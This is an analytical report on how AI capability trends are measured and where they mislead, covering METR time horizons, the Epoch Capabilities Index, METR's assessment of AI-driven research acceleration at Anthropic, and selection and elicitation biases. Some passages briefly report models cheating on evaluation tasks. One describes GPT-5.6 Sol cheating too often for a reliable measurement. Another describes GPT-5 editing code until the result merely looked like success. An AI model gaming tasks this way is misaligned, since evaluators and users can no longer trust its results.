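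The post *METR Time Horizons* made the boldest claim based on the January suite, estimating recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold under the original seven-month doubling time. The tenfold figure assumes a doubling every 3.5 months, a compromise between the post's estimates of about four months for 2024 and 2025 together and about three months for 2025 alone. It is a fair description of those two years but a much weaker forecast, and the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly.

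A bent line has more parameters than a straight one, so it can always fit at least as well, and a better fit alone is not enough reason to choose it. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight trend shapes by how well they predicted the scores of later models. It fitted each shape to the models available at a given date, predicted the scores of models from the next six months, then added the next model and repeated the process.

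Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for METR's horizons, the ECI and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The evidence favored this combination over a jump or faster improvement alone. The result held when Epoch AI changed its rules for selecting models. However, several steadily accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

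The date of the bend is uncertain too. A LessWrong user fitted a line with one bend to METR's data thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The bend usually fell between February and May 2024, but sometimes as early as the start of 2023. The usual dates are several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. This makes it less likely that reasoning models caused the whole change, though companies may have increased reinforcement learning before they released them. Epoch AI notes that several changes in training and use happened over the same few months.

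### A growth parameter that moves a forecast by decades

Some forecasters assume that each doubling will take less time than the last. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models this possibility with a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. Thomas Kwa of METR has pointed out that this parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it from.

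If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is 1, growth is exponential and the total is nT. The table uses a T of 4.3 months. Ten doublings would raise a 12-hour horizon to about six years of work.

| Growth factor d | Time for two doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.2 months | 28 months |
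| 1.0 | 8.6 months | 43 months |
| 1.1 | 9.0 months | 69 months |

After two doublings, the three forecasts are less than a month apart, which is smaller than the noise in a single model's horizon. After ten doublings, they are more than three years apart. With a d of 0.9, the horizon would become infinite after 43 months.

There are arguments for a d below 1. Greenblatt, for example, expected that once AIs had the general skills for tasks lasting a few months, those skills would also work for tasks lasting years. But this is a theory about how skills generalize, and the fitted line can't confirm it in advance.

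### Leaving out horizons above 16 hours

Dropping models with measurements above 16 hours before fitting a line removes those most likely to reveal an acceleration. An analyst might still reasonably drop them, because METR considers measurements in that range unreliable on the January suite.

In a hypothetical example, a new model comes out every two months, and the first has a horizon of two hours. The horizon doubles every four months until it reaches eight hours, and every two months after that. By month 16 there are nine models, and the latest has a horizon of 128 hours. A line through all nine gives a doubling time of 2.7 months. If the analyst drops every model above 16 hours, six remain and the line gives 3.5 months. Only one of the six comes from the faster period, so an analyst could easily dismiss it as a lucky result. When progress is faster, models cross the cutoff sooner and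 are dropped from the data.

Measurement noise adds to the problem. A model with a true horizon of 16 hours has about an even chance of measuring above the cutoff. The rule removes it only when its horizon is overestimated, so the remaining estimates near the cutoff are too low on average. This would flatten the end of the line even if the pace of progress had never changed.

Keeping the models at face value also has a drawback, since their horizons are noisy and probably too long. A standard statistical compromise for horizons too long for the test to measure reliably is to record them as "at least 16 hours" and fit a line that treats that figure as a minimum. This keeps the information that a model passed the cutoff by a certain date without relying on an exact figure. Using longer tasks, like those in METR's November suite, is a more complete solution.

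### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most consequential dispute about a bend concerns a different scale, the AECI, which is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR used it for the main public measurement in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

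Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR split the chart at October 2025 and found that scores had since risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio for models from all developers together was 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a ratio nearer 1.3 or 3.

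The choice of breakpoint can greatly change such a ratio. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published two versions of this comparison. With the break at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The earlier slope hardly changed, but the later one more than doubled because it covered only about two months, so a single strong model had a very large effect on it. METR's later slope is much better supported because it had half a year more data and several more models.

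METR's figure is still less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The interval covers noise under one method, but reasonable changes to the method give a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) agrees that the central finding is significant but observes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

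Readers can't fully check the conclusion either. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so METR may have better grounds for its estimate than the chart alone.

### The same chart redrawn

Two days after the assessment appeared, the LessWrong user dprkay began redrawing its chart, worried that METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). dprkay used Opus 5.5 to make versions without trend lines, with public models only, with one model family, and with a jump.

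In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos brought a single step up and that the pace was the same before and after it. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out, and notes that adding recent ones raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The internal points add less independent evidence than their number suggests, though. dprkay noticed that two of them have the same release dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of those models, a gap equal to about three weeks of progress. They may be other versions of the same underlying models. dprkay still agrees that a jump alone does not fit the full chart.

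A jump plus a bend fits. With a jump at Mythos, dprkay's later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio is 1.69 if the bend comes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. Both ratios are within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the chart can't rule out either version. The difference matters more for forecasts. If the earlier slope was about 15 points a year, two more years would add about 30 points after a jump alone, 50 after a jump with a bend of 1.63, and 58 after METR's bend of 1.9.

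Restricting the chart to one model family gives a steeper line. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's recent trend consists mainly of Opus models and rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. These slopes cannot both last, because Opus, the weaker family, would soon overtake Mythos. Anthropic may be training its Opus models on the outputs of Mythos, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. If so, a line fitted to Opus alone would overstate the long-term rate of progress.

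Comparing Anthropic with other companies raises doubts about the cause of the bend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by separating the ECI by developer. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same gain from reinforcement learning later.

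This account could help explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer, since the period before October 2025 then includes OpenAI's already faster progress. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but accepts that other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. The slope can't be used to test that guess, because different causes could produce the same bend.

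The ratio matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's interval for the ratio includes values above and below two, and a steeper baseline would lower the ratio, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on which earlier years are used to measure the fastest sustained rate.

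Forecasters have also reacted strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's twofold estimate and its 80% guess to calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. With the all-developer ratio of 1.4 and the same 80% share, the factor would be about 1.3, the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

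## Which models are tested and which results are published

A trend line can only include models that someone has tested and results that someone has published. Evaluators don't have time to test every model, and developers choose how to present their own models. Many analysts then keep only the record-setting models, those with the highest measured score so far when they came out.

Keeping only record-setting models makes the trend line higher and smoother, and also steeper if measurements get noisier over the years or more models compete for the record. Gaps in coverage mainly affect the newest part of the line. Launch reports tend to make the newest models look better than they are, and larger budgets for running those models can steepen the line. A poor test setup makes individual models look weaker than they are.

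### Keeping only the records

A small, cheap model that performs worse than last year's leader isn't relevant to what the best available AI can do. Epoch AI's frontier trend and the WeirdML trend both follow record-setting models for this reason. When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, it did not retest some models that had been far from the frontier at release, because they were unlikely to change the estimated trend (METR, 2026).

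The drawback is that a record can never fall. The LessWrong user tdko posted METR's results as they came out, and several were well below the record at the time. The table combines that thread's results with other horizons METR published for 2025 models on its original suite.

| Model | Released in 2025 | 50% horizon (minutes) | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 59 | Yes |
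| o3 | April | 92 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 80 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | June | 39 | No |
| Grok 4 | July | 110 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August | 137 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 113 | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 162 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 | Yes |

A straight line fitted to all nine models on a logarithmic scale has a doubling time of 144 days. Fitting only the six record-setting models gives 153 days, which is nearly the same slope. But the typical distance of a model from the line falls from about half a doubling to a quarter of one, and the line is nearly 20% higher in the middle of the year. Nine models are too few to prove much about the slope, but one would expect a closer fit after removing every result that fell short of the record.

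Some of the missing dips reflect real differences between companies, since Google's model was weaker at this kind of work. Others may be noise. In February 2026 METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 that was nearly three times that of Opus 4.5, and a horizon for GPT-5.3-Codex that was shorter than its predecessor's. Tdko thought this was probably noise. A chart of records would include the Opus 4.6 result but omit the one for GPT-5.3-Codex.

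### How luck produces records

A model can set a record because it is better than its rivals or because its measured score happened to come out too high. Suppose five models all have a true horizon of four hours, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of one doubling. The highest of the five errors averages about 1.16 standard deviations, so the best measured horizon is typically 4 × 2^1.16, or about nine hours. A chart of records would show that model at nine hours and might omit the other four.

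The bias grows with the noise and with the number of models tested:

| Equally good models tested | Best result if the error is half a doubling | Best result if the error is one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 2 | 4.9 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 5 | 6.0 hours | 9.0 hours |
| 10 | 6.8 hours | 11.6 hours |

Both columns are realistic. In its January note, METR wrote that its 95% intervals had historically extended about a factor of two in each direction, which implies a standard error of about half a doubling. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which implies about 0.9 doublings.

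However, these intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about whether the suite has the right tasks, and every model attempts the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy four-hour tasks, all five horizons come out too long together, and none of the models gains an advantage over the others. Only the part of the error that differs between models can decide which one gets the record. If σ is the standard deviation of each model's error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different models, then

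expected bias of the best result = σ × √(1 − ρ) × e

where e is the average highest value among that many independent draws from a standard normal distribution (1.16 for five models).

METR's note describes the error bars for comparisons between models as "a bit smaller" than those for individual horizons. This suggests that ρ is above one half, because the error of a comparison between two models with equal errors is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which is smaller than σ only if ρ exceeds that value. Shared tasks reduce the bias but don't remove it. With a ρ of one half, the best of the five models in the example would measure about seven hours instead of nine.

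If the noise and the number of competing models stayed constant, the bias would raise every record by a similar factor and leave the slope unchanged. But more companies build strong agents now than in 2020, and the suite has become noisier near its upper end. Suppose that over three years the number of equally good contenders rises from two to ten and the error grows from 0.5 to 0.9 doublings, with half of the error variance shared across models. The bias then grows by about 0.8 doublings, so a true doubling time of seven months would be measured as 6.1 months.

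This is close to a worst case because it assumes the contenders are equally good. When models improve quickly, most new ones beat the old record whether or not they are lucky, so selection causes less bias. The bias is greatest when several companies release similar models within a few weeks.

Which models appear on a chart of record scores also depends on the subject being measured. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Astra scored 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. Astra would therefore be the newest point on a chart of overall or mathematics records but would not appear on a chart of software engineering records.

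### Which models METR measures

METR tells readers not to treat its page of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritizes evaluations used to assess risks from AI autonomy, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the result.

METR skipped some models, although Nguyen and Fithian describe its chart as having been updated with each new release until it ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. In early September 2026, METR's page named three recent models that had no horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The list was incomplete because it omitted GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had tested that model in June and found that the horizon depended too much on how it counted cheating.

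METR added no models to the chart between May 8 and November 20, when Kinniment and colleagues published results on longer tasks, reportedly including results for GPT-6 Astra. At the January suite's doubling time of 131 days, the best time horizon would have doubled 1.5 times in those six and a half months. Someone who took the chart's last point as the current frontier in mid-November would therefore have underestimated the best horizon by a factor of nearly three.

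The missing results tend to come from the top of the chart. METR had the most trouble measuring the strongest models because the suite was nearly saturated, and Sol cheated too often for a robust estimate. If the missing models were above the trend, leaving them out flattens the line.

Some commentators filled the gap by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes these conversions and reports one that put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. In February, METR's results for Opus 4.6 had implied an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That increase would require 4.5 doublings in seven months, or one every 46 days, nearly three times the pace measured on the January suite. Such rapid growth is possible, but the conversion can't establish it, because no agent attempted METR's tasks to produce the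 new figure and the conversion is valid only if the old relationship between the two scales still holds.

### Publication delays and release dates

Testing a model takes METR at least one to two weeks. Its staff set up access, see how the model behaves on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures caused by the setup. They then launch about a thousand runs on the main tasks. The runs should take about a day, but the software often breaks or tasks need repair, and people have to review any suspicious runs at the end.

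The wait has varied a lot between models:

| Model | Released | Added to METR's page | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 6, 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | February 3, 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | February 4, 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | 15 days |

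METR plots each model at its release date, so publishing a result late doesn't move the point or change the long-run slope, but the newest part of the chart is provisional. If evaluators test the most impressive models first, the end of the line will look steep at first and flatten as weaker results arrive. A late result can also reveal that a model was ahead of everything released before it.

The release date is an imperfect choice, because a developer has usually had the model for some time before releasing it. If the lag between finishing a model and releasing it is always four months, the trend line is four months late but its slope is correct. A changing lag distorts the slope. Suppose companies cut the lag from six months to two over three years of releases. Those 36 months of releases then contain 40 months of progress, and a true doubling time of seven months appears as 6.3. If the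 lag instead grows from two months to six, the doubling time appears as 7.9 months.

Testing early versions of models causes a related problem. METR's last point before the November update was for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If a developer improves a model between the test and the release, the measured horizon will be too short for the model's release date. Staged releases also make the release date less clear. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations before offering it to paying users.

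Including unreleased models would solve part of this problem, but then the developer decides what outsiders can see. When METR assessed Anthropic, for example, it had to let the company redact non-public information, though it kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

### Choices in launch reports

The first scores for a new model often come from the company's own release announcement. The company picks the benchmarks, the tasks, the scaffold and how much computing power the model may use. If these choices change from one model to the next, they can distort a trend line even when the company is honest.

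In its April 2025 announcement of GPT-4.1, OpenAI reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, but explained that it had left out 23 problems whose solutions would not run on its infrastructure. If those counted as failures, the score would be 52.1%. In August, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on the same 477 problems. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500.

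GPT-5's score corresponds to about 357 solved problems. If it had failed all of the other 23 problems, its score on the full set would have been 71.5%, and if it had solved them all, 76.1%. It needed to solve 16 of the 23 to beat Opus 4.1, and at its usual success rate it would have solved about 17. The subset therefore gave no clear evidence that GPT-5 was behind Opus 4.1, but the announced lead of 0.4 points was far too small to establish that it was ahead. Using a fixed subset has little effect on the trend in OpenAI's own scores, but mixing scores on 477 problems with scores on 500 in one chart can change which models appear to set records.

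The number of attempts can affect a score more than the choice of tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% on a subset of 489 problems from the same benchmark, with one attempt at each. It also reported 70.3% for the same model with a setup that made several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke existing tests and used a second model to choose among the rest. The extra 6.6 points reflect a real ability that a customer could buy. But a chart that compares the higher score with an older model's single-attempt score makes the setup's effect look like an improvement in the model.

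OpenAI's 2026 models are a similar example. According to the trade publication R&D World, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 as a single model on one test, compared with 88.0 for GPT-5.5. In "ultra mode", where Sol hands parts of the work to other agents, it scored 91.9. Sol therefore gained 0.8 points over GPT-5.5 under similar conditions, and ultra mode added another 3.1. A chart using each model's best published score would show a gain of 3.9 points, about five times the gain from the model alone.

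Companies also choose the benchmarks that support their claims. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as state of the art in software engineering, among other fields. Lee's comparison put it three points behind Fable 5.1 on software benchmarks. Both can be true, because a model can lead on the tests in its launch report and trail on a wider selection. A trend built from launch reports will drift upward if each company highlights the tests on which its latest model improved most.

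### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Selection can also happen before the public sees any score. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows people two anonymous chatbots' answers to the same question, asks which is better and turns the votes into ratings. Shivalika Singh and colleagues' audit of it, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that some developers could test several private versions of a model at once without having to release them or reveal whose they were. The audit counted 43 private versions from Meta, including 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

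A company that tests many versions of a model can release the one with the highest rating, which is partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this process and concluded that it could help explain why the top-ranked model changed so quickly. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached first place on March 4, 2025.

The Arena's operators replied that they had published their policy on testing unreleased models in 2024 and that any developer could use it. They also objected that the simulation treated the versions as equally good, when a company may test several because some are better. Several of the audit's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, though that doesn't affect the count of versions.

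Both sides are partly right, and the size of the bias depends on how much the versions really differ. If the ratings of the 27 versions that Meta tested on the main leaderboard each have a random error of 10 points, and all versions are equally good, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high. If the versions' true quality also varies by 10 points, the winner will look about 28 points better than average, and on average half of that lead will be real. The half due to luck fades if the released model's rating comes from new votes, but not if the votes from the private test still count.

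Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, so these results provide little direct evidence about agents. The same process could affect any benchmark that a company can run repeatedly before a launch. METR's chart is less exposed to this problem because METR runs the tests itself and keeps most of the tasks private.

### Larger budgets that look like better models

Agents usually do better with larger budgets because they can reason for longer, test more of their own code and start again after a mistake. If evaluators give newer models larger budgets, the trend line combines gains from better models with gains from the extra budget.

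Suppose that each tenfold increase in an agent's token budget (tokens are the pieces of text it reads and writes) doubles its horizon, and that evaluators increase the budget tenfold every year. If the models would double their horizons every seven months on a fixed budget, the measured doubling time is

1/(1/7 + 1/12) = 4.4 months

The faster figure suits someone who wants to know what AI can do at any price. But that rate can't continue once raising the budget becomes too expensive, so an extrapolation needs to separate the growth that comes from larger budgets from the rest.

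METR limits the number of tokens a model can use and checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough, aiming to measure each model near the point where more tokens would no longer help. This is reasonable because many older agents got stuck long before they reached the limit, and giving them ten times as many tokens would have led to more repetition. Part of the improvement in newer agents is that they use large token budgets better. However, the cost of reaching a measured horizon can still rise from one model to the next without the chart showing it.

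At least in the early data, the agents were cheap enough that cost did not undermine the results. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human professional would have earned for the same work. That finding does not cover the much longer tasks that agents now attempt.

A better solution is to publish the cost with the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks with the same evaluation software. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. When costs are published, readers can compare agents at the same price and see when a higher score came only from spending more.

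In most of the comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy. An evaluator who always picks the highest reasoning setting may therefore understate what some models can do.

However, the leaderboard includes only two scaffolds for each benchmark, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, had 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds, but its leaderboard did not provide the detailed per-run costs that the first leaderboard does.

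Testing a wide range of agents also makes it more likely that the record score is partly luck. Each Terminal-Bench agent attempts 89 tasks five times, so chance differences between runs give its score a standard error of at most about 2.4 percentage points. Among 101 equally good agents, the top scorer would still typically land up to six points above its true level. If developers try more scaffolds with each new generation of models, this excess will grow over time and steepen the trend line.

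Time can serve the same purpose as cost. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Because Astra scored higher in less time, extra time can't explain the gain, although OpenAI based the times on simulations.

### When the setup holds a model back

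Elicitation means choosing a model's scaffold, instructions and settings to bring out what it can do. Poor elicitation makes the model's measured horizon too short. This error is easy to miss because a failure caused by the setup looks like a failure of the model.

METR published a horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5. A commenter in tdko's thread pointed out that it could have been 161 minutes without spurious failures, which are failures caused by something other than the model's ability. The difference is 18%, or about a month of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. This is small compared with the interval of one to 4.5 hours, but removing spurious failures can only raise the estimate, so the error does not average out across models as random noise does.

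A scaffold can suit some models better than others, so using the same one for every model can favor some of them. According to Epoch AI's page *METR Time Horizons*, METR used the same basic scaffold for most of the original models but had to modify it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. It now chooses from several scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. This gives each model a better chance to perform well but makes the comparison less uniform.

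A model's habits can also be a poor fit for the test. Another commenter in tdko's thread found that when a request rested on a mistaken assumption, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually stopped to ask for clarification, while GPT-5 kept changing the code until the result looked like success. The commenter preferred Sonnet's behavior but expected it to lower the model's score on METR's tasks, where nobody is there to answer. This is one user's experience, but it suggests how a model could become more useful while its measured horizon falls.

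The instructions in a scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats, as METR (2026) noted about its own prompts in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Since METR normally counts cheating as failure, a prompt that discourages cheating more effectively could lengthen the same model's horizon.

The effect of poor elicitation on the slope depends on when elicitation was worst. If early evaluators were inexperienced and have since improved, the oldest measured horizons are too short and the line is too steep. If evaluators now test unfamiliar models in a hurry, the newest measured horizons are too short and the line is too flat. Retesting old models with current scaffolds would help settle this, but some of those models are no longer available.

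## Comparing the trend with results on real work

METR and Epoch AI build their trend lines from tests. By late 2026, data were also available on work not designed as a test. OpenAI and Google had published figures on the tasks their researchers give agents, and other groups had tried agents on paid freelance projects and on their own staff's work.

Agents do much worse on this work than their benchmark horizons suggest, so a trend line based on benchmarks overstates how well they do real work. The gap may be a factor of ten or more, though some of it comes from differences in definition. The evidence on slope is mixed. OpenAI's figures fit either fast or slow growth, depending on how you read them, while scores on freelance projects have risen faster than METR's trend predicts. None of these sources covers enough dates to test whether progress was smooth.

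### OpenAI's figures on delegated research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers delegate to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

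OpenAI explained its method in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI measures difficulty by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its success chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The tasks are real, but leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favors work with a clear result, as automatic scoring does on a benchmark.

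The November figures also count a task as a failure if a person had to step in. This matters a lot because OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Some interventions help a stuck agent. Others may happen because a researcher left something out of the request or had a better idea halfway through, which can't happen on METR's tasks because their instructions are fixed.

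Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

### Turning the figures into time horizons

The two length bands are enough for a rough success curve. The table below treats each task as if its length were the logarithmic midpoint of its band, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

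| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can reportedly manage week-long tasks on METR's November suite, which is far above the October 50% horizon. If that report refers to a 50% success rate and a working week is 40 hours, the November horizon is about 18 times the October one.

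This could be due in good part to whose working time the classifier estimates. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time its own researchers would need, a two-hour task at OpenAI might be a task of ten hours or more by METR's standard.

The growth rate depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 4.3 months on METR's January suite. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because the October curve is flatter than the March one. But if both curves have the same steepness β, the horizon at every success rate doubled twice in seven months, or once every 3.5 months. METR found that a shared β gave the best predictions on its own tasks, so the 3.5-month estimate is at least as reasonable as the slower estimates.

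The 80% figure is also very sensitive to small changes in the results, since it lies well outside the two bands. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the worse performance would have lengthened both horizons. The 50% horizon would have been only eight minutes longer, but the 80% horizon would have risen from 16 minutes to 28.

### How people choose what to delegate

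Researchers at a company give each model whatever tasks they think it can usefully do, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same tasks. The researchers' judgment also changes as they learn. As The Rundown AI notes, better choices about what to delegate could explain some of OpenAI's improvement.

Suppose agents' success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve writing code for running models. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of all delegated tasks, overall success rises from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the models. A similar shift may have happened between January and August. OpenAI reports that the use of agents for monitoring runs and technical help increased notably in that period, though their use for every other kind of research work grew too.

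People can also become more ambitious, which has the opposite effect. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight human hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Separating tasks by length, as OpenAI does, prevents a shift toward longer tasks from lowering the success rate, but it doesn't correct for a shift toward vaguer or harder tasks of the same length. In the extreme case, if researchers always delegated tasks they thought had an even chance of working, the success rate would stay near 50% however good the models became.

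Delegation therefore has an uncertain effect on the slope, but it probably raises the level, because people tend to keep the work they expect an agent to fail at. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of agents' output. Agents would probably succeed less often on a random sample of researchers' tasks than on the tasks researchers chose to delegate.

A company could remove much of this bias by saving a fixed sample of old requests and running each new model on them. The sample would be a private benchmark, with some of the usual problems of benchmarks, but it would show whether a change in results came from the models or from the requests.

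### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam used the company data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of research tasks that agents can complete, and that the error is growing. Naam partly blames the preference for tasks that a program can grade.

Naam divided horizons converted from ECI scores by the horizons in OpenAI's data and in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, all at an 80% success rate. Another comparison uses *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025.

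| Source of the estimated 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, matched to the companies' models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI conversion, best model on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

The last row starts from an estimate of 26.7 hours, so the company horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 13 to 16 minutes implied by the two length bands, which suggests that Naam read the company's data correctly.

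The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are the fairest in the table because they compare like with like. The larger ratios in the last row compare the best model in the world with the models these two companies were using, which makes the gap about four times wider.

Even the 33-fold ratio compares company data with a converted figure, not a measured one. METR's February results for Claude Opus 4.6 implied an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, six times OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes. Newer models would probably have scored higher on METR's tasks, but nobody has published a direct measurement that shows a 33-fold gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and half of them come from the conversion.

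Google's own conclusions are consistent with a low level of capability. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI research at the company has not significantly accelerated end to end, and that some components are being automated while humans remain involved. Neither finding implies a particular horizon, since a shortage of computing power can hold up research even when agents do their tasks well.

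Naam's claim that the gap is growing has less support. Naam compares the growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October with the growth in the forecasts. This covers only four months, and small errors matter most at the 80% success rate. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's data from March to October show growth close to METR's trend.

### Three objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam answers the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some real tasks may be impossible.

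The ECI combines many subjects, so a model especially good at mathematics could get a horizon that overstates its ability in software work. Lee's breakdown suggests this effect is small, since GPT-6 Astra scored only two points lower in software engineering than overall. At Epoch AI's rough rate of five points per doubling, the two-point difference shortens the horizon by a factor of 1.3, which would cut a 33-fold gap to about 25-fold.

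The conversion also gives a sensible answer at a 50% success rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's January suite. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher on the index, which would give it a horizon of about 33 hours, not far from the reported working week. The estimate of an 80% horizon is less reliable because it depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, which nobody has measured on METR's tasks for these models.

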